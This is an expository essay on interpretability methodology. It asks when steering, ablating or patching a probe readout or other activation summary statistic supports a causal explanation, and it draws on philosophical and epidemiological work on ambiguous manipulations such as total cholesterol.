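# When does intervening on a summary statistic of activations validate a causal explanation?

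## Activations, summary statistics and the argument from a successful edit

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causal mechanisms inside neural networks that produce their behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with approaches that rely only on correlations between inputs and outputs. In a typical mechanistic interpretability experiment, a researcher intervenes on some internal quantity while the network runs and observes the output. Often the quantity is a single number, such as a score for how strongly the network's internal state resembles its state on cheerful text. If the output changes as predicted, the researcher concludes that the number explains the behavior. This inference is weaker than it seems, because many internal states share the same score and the experiment puts the network into only a few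 of them.

### Activation states and summary statistics

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and the next layer computes new lists from these. The list at one layer and token position is an *activation state*, written h. In Llama-2-7B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, h has 4,096 entries. Few of these entries are individually meaningful to a person, so researchers compute a shorter summary of h.

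The usual tool is a *linear probe*. The researcher collects activation states from many inputs, labels each one with a quantity of interest, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that the probe's *readout* for a state h, w·h + b, is close to the label. (The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and sums the results.) Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", took the activation state at the last token of the name, and fitted probes for the person's birth year. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that, after some preprocessing, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Probes began as a diagnostic, but they now also serve as safety monitors that look for misuse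 or deceptive intent, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

A readout is one example of a *summary statistic*, a number or short list of numbers S = g(h) computed from an activation state. Other examples are the norm of h (its length as a vector) and an average over neurons or tokens. For an average over tokens, h stands for the activation states at all the positions in the average. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines two of these operations by averaging the layer-20 states over every token of a response and then projecting the average onto a vector for a personality trait. Neuroscientists who use brain scans also have to work with averages, because a single voxel typically gives the mean activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

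Each of these functions maps many states to the same value. With two entries, for example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5, and (3, 4) and (3, −100) have the same projection onto the first axis. With 4,096 entries, fixing a probe's readout leaves 4,095 degrees of freedom. Adding any vector u with w·u = 0 to h leaves the readout unchanged, however large u is. Each state that gives S the value s is a *realization* of s, and S is a *macro-variable*, a coarse variable whose value is determined by finer ones.

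### Steering, ablation, patching and DAS

Researchers intervene because a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. In the birth-year experiment, an ordinary least-squares probe decoded the year best, with a mean squared error of 0.067 on a standardized scale, against 0.25 for a probe with a penalty on large weights. Emneby and colleagues then replaced the component of h along each probe's direction with the same component from a run on a different person. If the model uses that direction for birth year, the decade it predicts should move toward the other person's. Swapping along the more accurate probe's direction left the squared error from that target at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while swapping along the penalized probe's direction reduced it to 7.1.

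An *edit* is any intervention on an activation state. *Steering* adds a vector d to the state h, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength. A common choice for d is a difference in means, which is the average state on prompts that express a concept minus the average on prompts that do not (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). One popular version, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of paired texts and adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Its predecessor used a single pair (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

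*Ablation* replaces part of h with a reference value, such as zero or an average, to remove that part's contribution. To ablate a direction v of length 1, the researcher subtracts (v·h)v from h. This makes the projection onto v zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

*Patching* copies all or part of an activation state from one run into another. Typically the researcher chooses a "clean" prompt that produces the behavior and a "corrupted" one that does not, runs the corrupted prompt with some activations copied from the clean run, and measures how much of the behavior returns. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) scores this as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is a measure of the behavior in that run. The score is zero if none of the behavior returns and one if all of it does. A patch can also copy only the component along a single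 direction v. If h is the state in the run under test and k is the state in the other run, the edited state is h + (v·k − v·h)v. The birth-year experiment uses this swap.

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, chooses the direction by optimizing the swap itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a network small enough to check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is "true" only when both are 1. Two neurons and an output do the work:

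- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, with "true" for anything above zero

One hypothesis is that some internal variable stores the first input. To test it, researchers can take a run on (0, 1), where the answer is "false", and set that variable to its value in a run on (1, 1). The answer should flip to "true". Copying the neuron h₁ across gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". But the direction v = (0.94, 0.34) has v·h = x₁ exactly, and a swap along v gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is "true". The hypothesis was right, but the variable lies along v rather than in h₁ alone. DAS finds such directions by gradient descent, adjusting a rotation of the axes until swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. In a harder task, where a network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were of the same kind (both equal or both unequal),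 DAS found an alignment under which every swap had the predicted effect. Because the search optimizes for successful swaps, success on the swaps it used is weak evidence, so researchers test the result on new ones.

### What counts as an intervention on a variable

The small network is already a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables with an equation that computes each one from its direct causes. Larger networks are also structural causal models. Asiaee writes a network with two hidden layers as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input and Y the output. The input determines the values of all the other variables.

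Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. On the input (0, 1), the small network has h₁ = −0.34 and an output of −1.2. Replacing the equation for h₁ with h₁ = 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true". The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. The barometer's reading and the storm are both effects of atmospheric pressure, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the dial by hand doesn't affect the weather.

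For an experiment to show that X causes Y, the manipulation itself has to be clean. The philosopher James Woodward gave the standard conditions. In the form that Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives them, an intervention I on X is ideal with respect to Y when:

1. I sets X in a way that makes X independent of its other causes;
2. I does not cause Y by any path that bypasses X;
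3. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that lies on a path bypassing X.

A placebo effect violates the condition on bypassing paths, because giving patients a pill can speed their recovery by raising their expectations, regardless of what the drug does.

Edits to a network meet these conditions to different degrees. Patching or ablating a direction fixes the projection onto it. Steering adds αd to the activations, which shifts the readout to w·h + αw·d but leaves it varying with the prompt. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, would class steering as a soft intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with a new one, whereas a hard intervention replaces it with a constant. The researcher mostly controls statistical independence, because they choose both the prompts and the edits. Researchers can also measure and set every number in a network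 exactly, which is a large advantage over medicine and economics.

The problem of bypassing paths is more specific to summary statistics. The researcher calculates S = g(h) separately, and S does not appear in the network's equations. Later layers compute with the entries of h. The researcher can set S only by setting h, so every intervention on S also selects one h from all those that give S the same value.

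### The argument and its four premises

Papers often move from a successful edit to a causal claim within a single sentence. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that if patching an activation shifts the prediction, that activation is "causally responsible for that behavior". *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, requires evidence of effects on the output before concluding that a model uses a direction to represent a concept, and it uses steering to get that evidence. Another survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), treats steering as a test of whether an explanation captures a real mechanism or only a correlation, but warns that the effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompts.

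*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, provides a full example of this reasoning. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They averaged its activation states over the tokens of those stories and subtracted the mean across emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The projection onto the "blissful" vector, measured over the tokens describing an activity, correlated at 0.71 with that activity's score. Adding the "blissful" vector at those tokens, at half the average norm of the model's activation states, raised the scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile"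 lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely tracked the original correlation (r = 0.85). The researchers concluded that the vectors are causally relevant to the model's self-reported preferences.

The experiment gives good evidence about what adding these vectors does, and the agreement across 35 emotions is unlikely to be luck. The claim that the model, left alone, prefers an activity because its "blissful" readout is high needs further evidence, because the experiment raised each emotion's readout in only one way, by adding the same vector. A different edit that produced the same readout might have had a different effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If editing activations induces refusal,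 researchers can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism.

Written out, the argument runs as follows. An edit set S to s, and the behavior changed as predicted. Therefore the value of S explains the behavior in *natural runs*, meaning runs on ordinary inputs with no edit. To get from the first statement to the second, one needs four premises:

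1. The effect does not depend on which realization of s the edit produced. This can fail because later layers compute with the whole activation state, so two realizations of s may lead to different behavior, just as two patients with the same total cholesterol can face different risks of heart disease.
2. The edit had no side effects that account for the change. This can fail because an edit that moves S usually moves other features of the activation state as well, and one of those may have changed the behavior.
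3. The behavior came about through the natural mechanism, the computation that produces it in natural runs. This can fail because, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, an edit can create a state unlike any that ordinary inputs produce and so activate a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive in natural runs but ends in the predicted output.
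4. S is the right variable to cite, not merely one that tracks the effect. This can fail because many statistics change together under the same edit, and S may be standing in for another of them.

The requirement that all realizations agree follows from the causal claim itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the most natural reading, "if an intervention set X to x, then Y would be y" is true only if every such intervention, in the relevant background circumstances, would lead to y. An engineer who wants to change a model's behavior, and who will always use the same edit, does not need this agreement, even if another edit with the same readout would have done something else. Someone explaining a natural run does need it, because the realization then comes from the input and may be nothing like the one in the experiment.

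## When setting a variable to a value has no single effect

The worry behind premise 1 is much older than interpretability research. Epidemiologists ask whether "surgery" has one effect when surgeons differ in skill, and philosophers of science ask whether a variable such as total cholesterol has a single effect. Their examples are far simpler than a language model, and a reader can work out every number in the best-known one by hand.

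### Total cholesterol and heart disease

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical example. An observational study convinces researchers that high cholesterol causes heart disease, so they recommend low-cholesterol diets. They do not know that cholesterol comes in two forms, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results.

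In the version with numbers, HDL and LDL can each be Low or High. Total cholesterol is Low when both are low, High when both are high, and Medium when they differ. A fifth of the population has high HDL and two fifths have high LDL, independently of each other. With the risks that Spirtes and Scheines invented, the population looks like this:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
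|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. Setting a patient's total cholesterol to Medium is an example. The risk is 0.1 if the treatment leaves HDL high and LDL low, but 0.8 if it leaves HDL low and LDL high. The population rate is about 0.48 (the sum of each group's share times its risk), so reaching Medium can be much better or much worse than doing nothing, depending on the resulting HDL and LDL levels.

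Among people who already have Medium total cholesterol, about 73% have the harmful mix, so the group's rate of heart disease is 0.268/0.44, or about 0.61. Nobody in the population has a risk of 0.61. The rate is a good prediction for someone when we know only that their total cholesterol is Medium, but it is a bad prediction for either treatment.

A randomized trial has the same problem. Suppose a company tests a drug that brings every patient to Medium by making HDL high and LDL low. Random assignment removes confounding, the drug has no other effects, and the sample is very large. Heart disease develops in 10% of the treated group and 48% of the untreated group, so the company concludes that Medium cholesterol protects the heart. A rival tests a drug that brings every patient to Medium with low HDL and high LDL, and finds a rate of 80%. If a drug produces this harmful mix in a fraction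 q of patients and the protective mix in the rest, the rate is 0.1 + 0.7q, so trials of different drugs could yield any rate from 0.1 to 0.8. As Spirtes and Scheines point out, nothing in any one trial would indicate that the result depended on how the drug changed total cholesterol. Enrolling more patients would only make the first company more confident in its 10% figure.

They would accept several answers about what setting total cholesterol to Medium does. One can give the whole range of effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying mixes, or admit that one can't tell. They call it misleading to give a single number with no sign that other numbers were possible, and the trial gives a single number.

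In a steering experiment, the readout corresponds to total cholesterol, the entries of h to HDL and LDL, and the steering vector to the drug. Repeating the experiment on a thousand more prompts is like enrolling more patients in a trial of the same drug. The starting states vary, but the vector moves them all in the same direction.

### When the mix does not matter

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the risks of heart disease. The risk is now 0.1 when total cholesterol is Low, 0.3 when it is Medium, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL, and 0.8 when it is High. A doctor who sets total cholesterol to Medium therefore produces a risk of 0.3, however they do it. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect *determinate*. HDL and LDL are still the causes, but their total is enough to predict the risk.

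The same manipulation can have a determinate effect on one outcome and an indeterminate effect on another. The cholesterol example includes a second illness, "Disease 1", whose risk depends only on HDL and is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Setting total cholesterol to Medium therefore gives a risk of Disease 1 of either 0.2 or 0.9, depending on HDL, while the same patients' risk of heart disease is 0.3 either way. So whether setting a readout has a determinate effect depends on which behavior is being measured. It might have a determinate effect on which of two activities a model chooses but not on how the model justifies the choice.

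Disease 1 also provides a clue when researchers record total cholesterol and illnesses but cannot measure HDL or LDL. In the first example, among people with Medium total cholesterol, about 36% of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it, because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL. In the second example, both figures are 30%. Algorithms that infer causes from data can use this kind of independence. Spirtes and Scheines report that the right output for the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is "can't tell" in the first example, but that the data are enough to predict the effect in the second, even if manipulations may be ambiguous.

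They had to weaken a standard assumption called *faithfulness* to get the second result. Faithfulness holds that any independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph, not from numbers that happen to cancel or coincide. In the second example, the two Medium mixes have the same risk only because two separate parameters are both 0.3, a coincidence that faithfulness rules out. One justification for the assumption is that if parameters were drawn from a continuous range, exact coincidences would have probability zero. This suggests that a determinate effect needs a reason, such as a process in the body that responds only to the total or, in a network, later layers that use h only through w·h. Without such a reason, there is little basis for expecting two realizations to have exactly the same effect.

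### Heterogeneous variables

Dong uses this example to define a *heterogeneous* variable. X is heterogeneous with respect to Y if there are several ways of setting X to the same value x, and they lead to significantly different probability distributions of Y even when all the interventions are ideal. The definition requires ideal interventions because two trials can also disagree when one of the treatments has a side effect, as in the dispute over whether obesity shortens life. If X is heterogeneous, the trials would disagree even without side effects.

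Dong distinguishes two sources of heterogeneity. X may be an aggregate of components with different effects, like total cholesterol, or X may affect different people differently, as when a drug relieves some headaches and not others. Steering experiments can have both. Two vectors that raise the readout equally may act differently on the same prompt, and one vector may work on some prompts and fail on others. Testing one vector on many prompts shows how its effect varies between prompts but reveals little about variation between vectors, which premise 1 is mainly about.

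Changing X while holding everything else constant does not fix the problem when X is an aggregate. As Dong explains, a doctor who changes total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed is just intervening on LDL. A toy network shows the difficulty. Let S = h₁ + h₂, let the output be h₁ − h₂, and start from (0, 0). Three researchers each raise S by 2.

- One holds h₂ fixed, reaches (2, 0), and sees the output rise to 2.
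- Another holds h₁ fixed, reaches (0, 2), and sees it fall to −2.
- The last holds the difference between the two fixed, reaches (1, 1), and sees no change.

Each can truthfully say that they changed S and kept "the rest" of the state constant. Changing h only along the probe's direction w is another choice of this kind, which treats everything perpendicular to w as the rest. This choice is geometrically natural, but the later layers may not divide the state in the same way.

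Statistical adjustment doesn't help either, because no confounder causes the problem. When the heterogeneity is too great, Dong proposes replacing X with its components. For a readout, that would mean citing several directions in the activation state, or a different direction.

### Versions of treatment

Epidemiologists approach the same difficulty through *versions* of a treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Yⱼ(a, k) for the outcome that person j would have if they received treatment a in version k. If a = 1 means surgery and a hospital has three surgeons, then Yⱼ(1, 1), Yⱼ(1, 2) and Yⱼ(1, 3) are the patient's outcomes under each of them. Two conditions let researchers drop k and speak of the effect of surgery:

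1. *Treatment-variation irrelevance*: Yⱼ(a, k) = Yⱼ(a, k′) for every person j and any two versions k and k′ of treatment a.
2. *Consistency*: if person j in fact received treatment a, the outcome that researchers observed equals Yⱼ(a), the outcome j would have had if someone had set the treatment to a.

Many authors use "consistency" for both conditions together. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* notes that violating it means comparing different treatments under the same label. For an edit, condition 1 is premise 1, with prompts in place of patients and realizations in place of surgeons. Condition 2 connects the experiment to natural runs, where nobody has set anything.

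*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses invented golf data to illustrate the gap between natural and imposed treatments. On a short hole, golfers who take their second shot with a putter finish in two strokes or fewer 10% of the time, compared with 1% for those who use an iron. But golfers usually putt because the ball is already on the green. The position of the ball is a version of the treatment, and forcing someone to putt from the rough would create a version that seldom occurs otherwise. The difference in scores may come entirely from the ball's position and not from the choice of club.

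Knaeble and colleagues measure the resulting bias by subtracting the imposed outcome from the natural outcome for the treatment, doing the same for the control, and subtracting the second difference from the first. Once researchers have dealt with ordinary confounding, the causal effect is the difference in natural data minus this bias. In the cholesterol example, people with naturally Medium cholesterol have a risk 0.21 higher than people at Low. The drug that leaves HDL high lowers the risk by 0.30 relative to Low, so the bias is 0.51. The other drug raises the risk by 0.40, so the bias is −0.19. So if a readout's natural correlation with a network's behavior closely matches the effect of steering, as it did across 35 emotions in Claude, that is some evidence that the edit resembles natural variation. The evidence would be stronger if several different edits produced the same match.

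VanderWeele and Hernan show that even when versions of a treatment differ in their effects, a randomized trial estimates the average effect under whatever policy assigned the versions. This average is the relevant number for a patient who has to decide about surgery and can't choose the surgeon. But it depends on the policy. Surgery might work better than radiation on average even if the best version of radiation, which few patients currently get, would work better than every version of surgery.

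This suggests that we can give an ambiguous manipulation a definite meaning by specifying how often each version occurs. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss an earlier study of how heart disease would change if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. One plan in the study was to assign exactly 30 minutes to everyone who did less. Another was to draw a number of minutes at random from similar people who already did 30 or more. Both plans give everyone at least 30 minutes, but they can have different effects.

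VanderWeele and Hernan treat separately the case where the version comes first and the researcher computes the "treatment" from it. In their example, 229 older adults had loneliness scores from 20 to 80 and were split into two groups at 35. After adjustment, the lonelier group scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms at the next follow-up. If no confounding remained, this difference would be the result of a hypothetical trial that assigned each person to one side of the cut and gave them a loneliness score drawn at random from those of similar people on that side. They note that nobody could realistically run such a trial.

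A summary statistic is of this kind, because the network computes h first and the researcher computes S from it. But the imaginary trial can be run on a network. The researcher can collect many natural runs in which S = s, choose one at random, and patch its whole activation state into the run under test. In the cholesterol example, the corresponding trial would give each patient a mix drawn from people who are naturally at Medium, and the rate would be 0.61. This number has a clear meaning, but treating it as the effect of S attributes to S the effects of everything that natural states with that value tend to share. It also averages over patients at 0.1 and patients at 0.8, so it does little to explain what happened to any one of them.

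### Some interventions or all of them

How much agreement between interventions does a causal claim require? Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, sets out a weak and a strong criterion for saying that X causes Y in given background circumstances:

- *Weak*: there are different values x₁ and x₂ of X, and different values y₁ and y₂ of Y, such that **some** intervention that changes X from x₁ to x₂ would change Y from y₁ to y₂.
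- *Strong*: there are such values for which **all** interventions that change X from x₁ to x₂ would change Y from y₁ to y₂.

Woodward doesn't think either criterion is the correct one. He sees them as different ways of making causal language more precise, and he mostly uses the weak criterion because the strong one rules out many claims that people ordinarily accept. He cites Spirtes and Scheines in support of the strong criterion. If interventions that set X to the same value lead to different outcomes, one can argue that the intervention is ambiguous and that the statement about what would happen is false.

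The weak criterion is easy to meet. One drug moves total cholesterol from Low to Medium and lowers the probability of heart disease, Y, from 0.4 to 0.1. Another makes the same change in total cholesterol but raises Y to 0.8. Either result is enough to establish that total cholesterol causes heart disease in the weak sense, although the two would lead a doctor to give opposite advice.

The strong criterion requires agreement for only one pair of values. Low and High total cholesterol each have a single realization, so every intervention that takes a patient from Low to High changes the risk from 0.4 to 0.3. Total cholesterol therefore passes the strong test even in the first example, where setting it to Medium has no single effect. Premise 1, however, requires agreement at the values that appear in the explanation. A researcher who says that a model refused because its readout was 4 needs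 all realizations of 4 to have the same effect, and agreement at 0 and 10 would not be enough.

Woodward also defines a condition that covers all values of X at once. The fine-grained variables are *conditionally irrelevant* to an outcome, given X, if interventions on X and interventions on the fine-grained variables can each change the outcome, but once an intervention has fixed X, changing the fine-grained variables without changing X makes no difference to the outcome. In the second cholesterol example, HDL and LDL matter to heart disease but are conditionally irrelevant given their total. Woodward stresses that this is much stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that different fine-grained states can give X the same value. Arithmetic alone makes every readout multiply realizable, but whether the differences between its realizations are irrelevant to a behavior depends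 on what the later layers do.

Full conditional irrelevance is probably rare, and Woodward allows weaker forms. The details might be irrelevant for almost all fine-grained states, or within the range of values that usually occur. Given a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, all arrangements of its molecules except a set of measure zero lead to the same large-scale behavior. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, develops the approximate version, which requires that P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B), where A is the outcome, B is the coarse fact and b is the fine-grained fact underneath it. Exceptions come from "deviant microstates", which stating background conditions can sometimes exclude. For example, if a gene protected its carriers from the cancers that smoking causes, one could restore the generalization about smoking by restricting it to people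 without the gene.

Robertson's condition is about probabilities, while Woodward insists on what would happen under interventions, and the difference matters for edited networks. Exceptional states are harmless in a gas because the gas is almost never in one, but a researcher's edit is not a random draw from the states that the network normally visits. An optimizer that searches for edits with a striking effect, as DAS searches for successful swaps, could select an exceptional state because of its unusual effect.

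### What one successful edit establishes

If the "blissful" edit, which raised activities' scores by 212 points on average, had no side effects, it meets the weak criterion, because some intervention on the readout changes Claude's stated preferences. But the experiment used only one vector per emotion, so we can't tell whether all edits with the same readout would have the same effect, as premise 1 requires.

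Requiring the same effect from literally all edits that give the readout the same value would be unreasonable, because adding an enormous vector perpendicular to w can reduce the model's output to nonsense without changing the readout. The claim therefore has to specify a set of *permitted* realizations, such as the states that occur on ordinary inputs or the states that a certain family of edits can reach. This choice can determine whether setting the variable has a single effect. According to *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026), an average in a linear system always has a well-defined effect if the only permitted interventions shift every component by the same amount, but arbitrary interventions that set the same average can easily have different effects.

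Researchers can then sample from the permitted set. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes drawing a value for the coarse variable, then drawing a state at random from the fine-grained states that give it that value. If 100 independent draws all have the predicted effect, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the permitted states are exceptions, as weighted by the distribution that produced the draws. After only one successful draw, up to 95% could be exceptions at the same confidence level. The calculation doesn't apply to a steering vector that a researcher picked because it worked, since that isn't a random draw.

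Dong thinks coarse variables are still worth using. They are easier to measure, make models simpler, and pick out patterns that hold across many different cases, so some heterogeneity can be acceptable. In Dong's example, biodiversity tends to go with stable ecosystems, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact, and hence in stability, so adding species to stabilize an ecosystem may fail. Diversity can still be a well-defined cause among ecosystems whose species interact in roughly similar ways. The analogous claim for a readout would cover only prompts and edits of a similar kind.

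Epidemiologists face much the same problem. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a rehabilitation trial in which researchers wanted to know how much of the benefit came through physical activity. They had to assume that every way of bringing a patient to a given level of activity would have the same effect on leg function, an assumption that was "at best only approximately satisfied". *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* suggests that no exposure in epidemiology is strictly free of variation, so researchers should say which variations their estimate includes and how the effects are likely to differ. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that everyday causal talk often concerns variables whose effects depend heavily on how one changes them, and that it may be hard to find even a weak consistency condition that such variables satisfy.

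Whether heterogeneity is moderate depends on how it compares with the effect of the variable. In the first cholesterol example, going from Low to High changes the risk by 0.1, while exchanging one Medium mix for the other changes it by 0.7, so the total predicts a treatment's effect poorly. If the two mixes in the second example had risks of 0.28 and 0.32, the effect would no longer be strictly determinate, but the spread of 0.04 would be small beside the difference of 0.7 between Low and High, and a doctor could reasonably keep using the total. Researchers can make the same comparison for an edit. If other permitted ways of raising the "blissful" readout by the same amount moved the scores by between 180 and 240 points, the readout would be a good summary of what the edits did. If they moved the scores by anything from −100 to 300, the figure of 212 would mainly describe the effect of one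 vector.

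## Conditions under which a summary statistic has a determinate effect

In a linear network, we can calculate exactly how much the effects of two edits with the same readout will differ. This calculation gives a simple condition for premise 1, which most of the formal work on coarse causal variables generalizes.

### The linear case

If the later layers of the toy network with S = h₁ + h₂ now compute a behavior y = 3h₁ − h₂, the same three edits, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), still raise S by 2 but change y by 6, −2 and 2 respectively. More generally, any edit of the form (1 + t, 1 − t) raises S by 2 and changes y by 2 + 4t, so a researcher who can choose t freely can produce any change in y.

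To see where the disagreement comes from, write w = (1, 1) for the weights in S and c = (3, −1) for the weights in y. Then split c into a multiple of w and a remainder perpendicular to w:

(3, −1) = 1 × (1, 1) + (2, −2)

An edit d changes y by bΔS + r·d, where ΔS is the change in S, b = 1 is the multiple, and r = (2, −2) is the remainder.

| Edit d | ΔS | bΔS | r·d | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
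| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The term bΔS is the same for every edit that raises S by 2, but r·d depends on the realization. If researchers may add any vector, r·d is constant across realizations only when r is zero. Then c = bw, which means that the later layers weight the entries of h in the same proportions as S does. The behavior 5h₁ + 5h₂ meets this condition, and all three edits raise it by 10.

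With 4,096 entries, the condition fixes 4,095 ratios between weights, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained to predict a label to get them all right. Even a small mismatch can matter a lot. Suppose the cosine similarity between w and c is 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The remainder r is then 0.44 times as long as c. An edit of length 1 along w has a large effect on y, but adding a perpendicular component of length 2.1 in the worst direction cancels that effect without changing the readout.

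### Restricting the edits

The condition is weaker if researchers only make edits in some subspace D, such as all linear combinations of a few steering vectors. The effect of S is then determinate if a single number b satisfies c·d = b(w·d) for every d in D. The components of c and w orthogonal to D can differ by any amount.

The value of b depends on D. In the example, b is 1 if D contains only multiples of (1, 1), 3 if it contains only multiples of (2, 0), and −1 if it contains only multiples of (0, 2). The multiples of any one vector that changes S meet the condition, so a steering experiment with one such vector in a linear network can't fail this test. Doubling the strength doubles the changes in S and y, and the plot of y against S is a straight line whichever vector the researcher picked. A straight dose-response line is therefore no evidence that other edits with the same readout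 would have the same effect on y. To test that in a linear network, a researcher needs as many independent vectors as D has dimensions, and all of them have to give the same b.

*A Unified Theory of Scale* proves a version of this condition for averages over geographic zones, such as the mean of some quantity in a census tract. Each location i in the zone has a weight wᵢ (its population, for instance), a cause Xᵢ and an outcome Yᵢ that rises by βᵢ for each unit of Xᵢ. Setting the zone's mean of X has a well-defined effect on its mean of Y if and only if some number b satisfies

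Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ

for every permitted change s. If all changes are permitted, every βᵢ has to be the same. For uniform shifts, b is the weighted average of the βᵢ. In the paper's example, β is 2 in one of two equally weighted locations and 0 in the other, so b is 1 for uniform shifts, but changing X in only one location gives 2 or 0.

The theorem assumes that effects are linear, which is false of a neural network. In a nonlinear network, y must equal f(S) for some function f throughout the permitted states, so that the rest of the state is, in Woodward's terms, conditionally irrelevant. For very small edits, the gradient of y (its rate of change with respect to each entry of h) replaces c, but the gradient varies from state to state. If S = h₁ + h₂ and y = h₁h₂, equal small increases in h₁ and h₂ have equal effects on y at (1, 1), while at (3, 1) the increase in h₂ has three times the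 effect. The size of the edit also matters. Starting from (1, 1), adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) raises S by 2, but the first two edits raise y by 2 and the third raises it by 3. A researcher who found that small edits with the same effect on S had the same effect on y for one prompt would still have to check larger edits and other prompts.

### When the direction of causation depends on the edit

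So far, the choice of edit has affected only the size and sign of an effect. In a toy model from *Phenomenological Causality*, it also determines which of two summary statistics is the cause. X₁ causes Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁, and Y₂ causes X₂, with X₂ = Y₂. The summary statistics are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys.

Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ finds that adding 2 to X₁ raises both averages by 1, while adding 2 to Y₁ raises only the Y average. They conclude that the X average causes the Y average. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ concludes the reverse, because adding 2 to Y₂ raises both averages, while adding 2 to X₂ raises only the X average. Neither has made a mistake in their experiment. The paper concludes that the causal direction between the averages depends on the available actions as well as the system.

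In a network, two statistics from different layers of a single forward pass don't have this problem, because the earlier layer can affect the later one but not the reverse. Statistics averaged over the tokens of a response could have it, because the model's states at early tokens influence its states at later ones. Suppose a researcher averages the readouts for two personality traits, A and B, over a response. Each trait early in the response may affect the other trait later on. The researcher could then conclude that A causes B or that B causes A, depending on which tokens they edit.

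The paper proposes making a list of elementary actions part of the definition of cause. Roughly, X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation. One advantage is that a causal claim about two averages then comes with a statement of the edits it covers. But two researchers with different lists can both be right when they appear to contradict each other.

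### The norm at the final normalization layer

We can tell from the architecture that some parts of a language model satisfy the condition. A typical model normalizes its final activation state h just before producing its output. The simplest version, which the Llama models use, divides h by a number proportional to its norm. The output weights then turn the normalized state into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the probability of each token is proportional to e raised to its logit.

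If an edit adds to h a vector u that the output weights map to zero, the edit still changes the norm of h. The model divides h by this norm before computing the logits, so doubling the norm halves every logit. The logits depend on u only through the norm.

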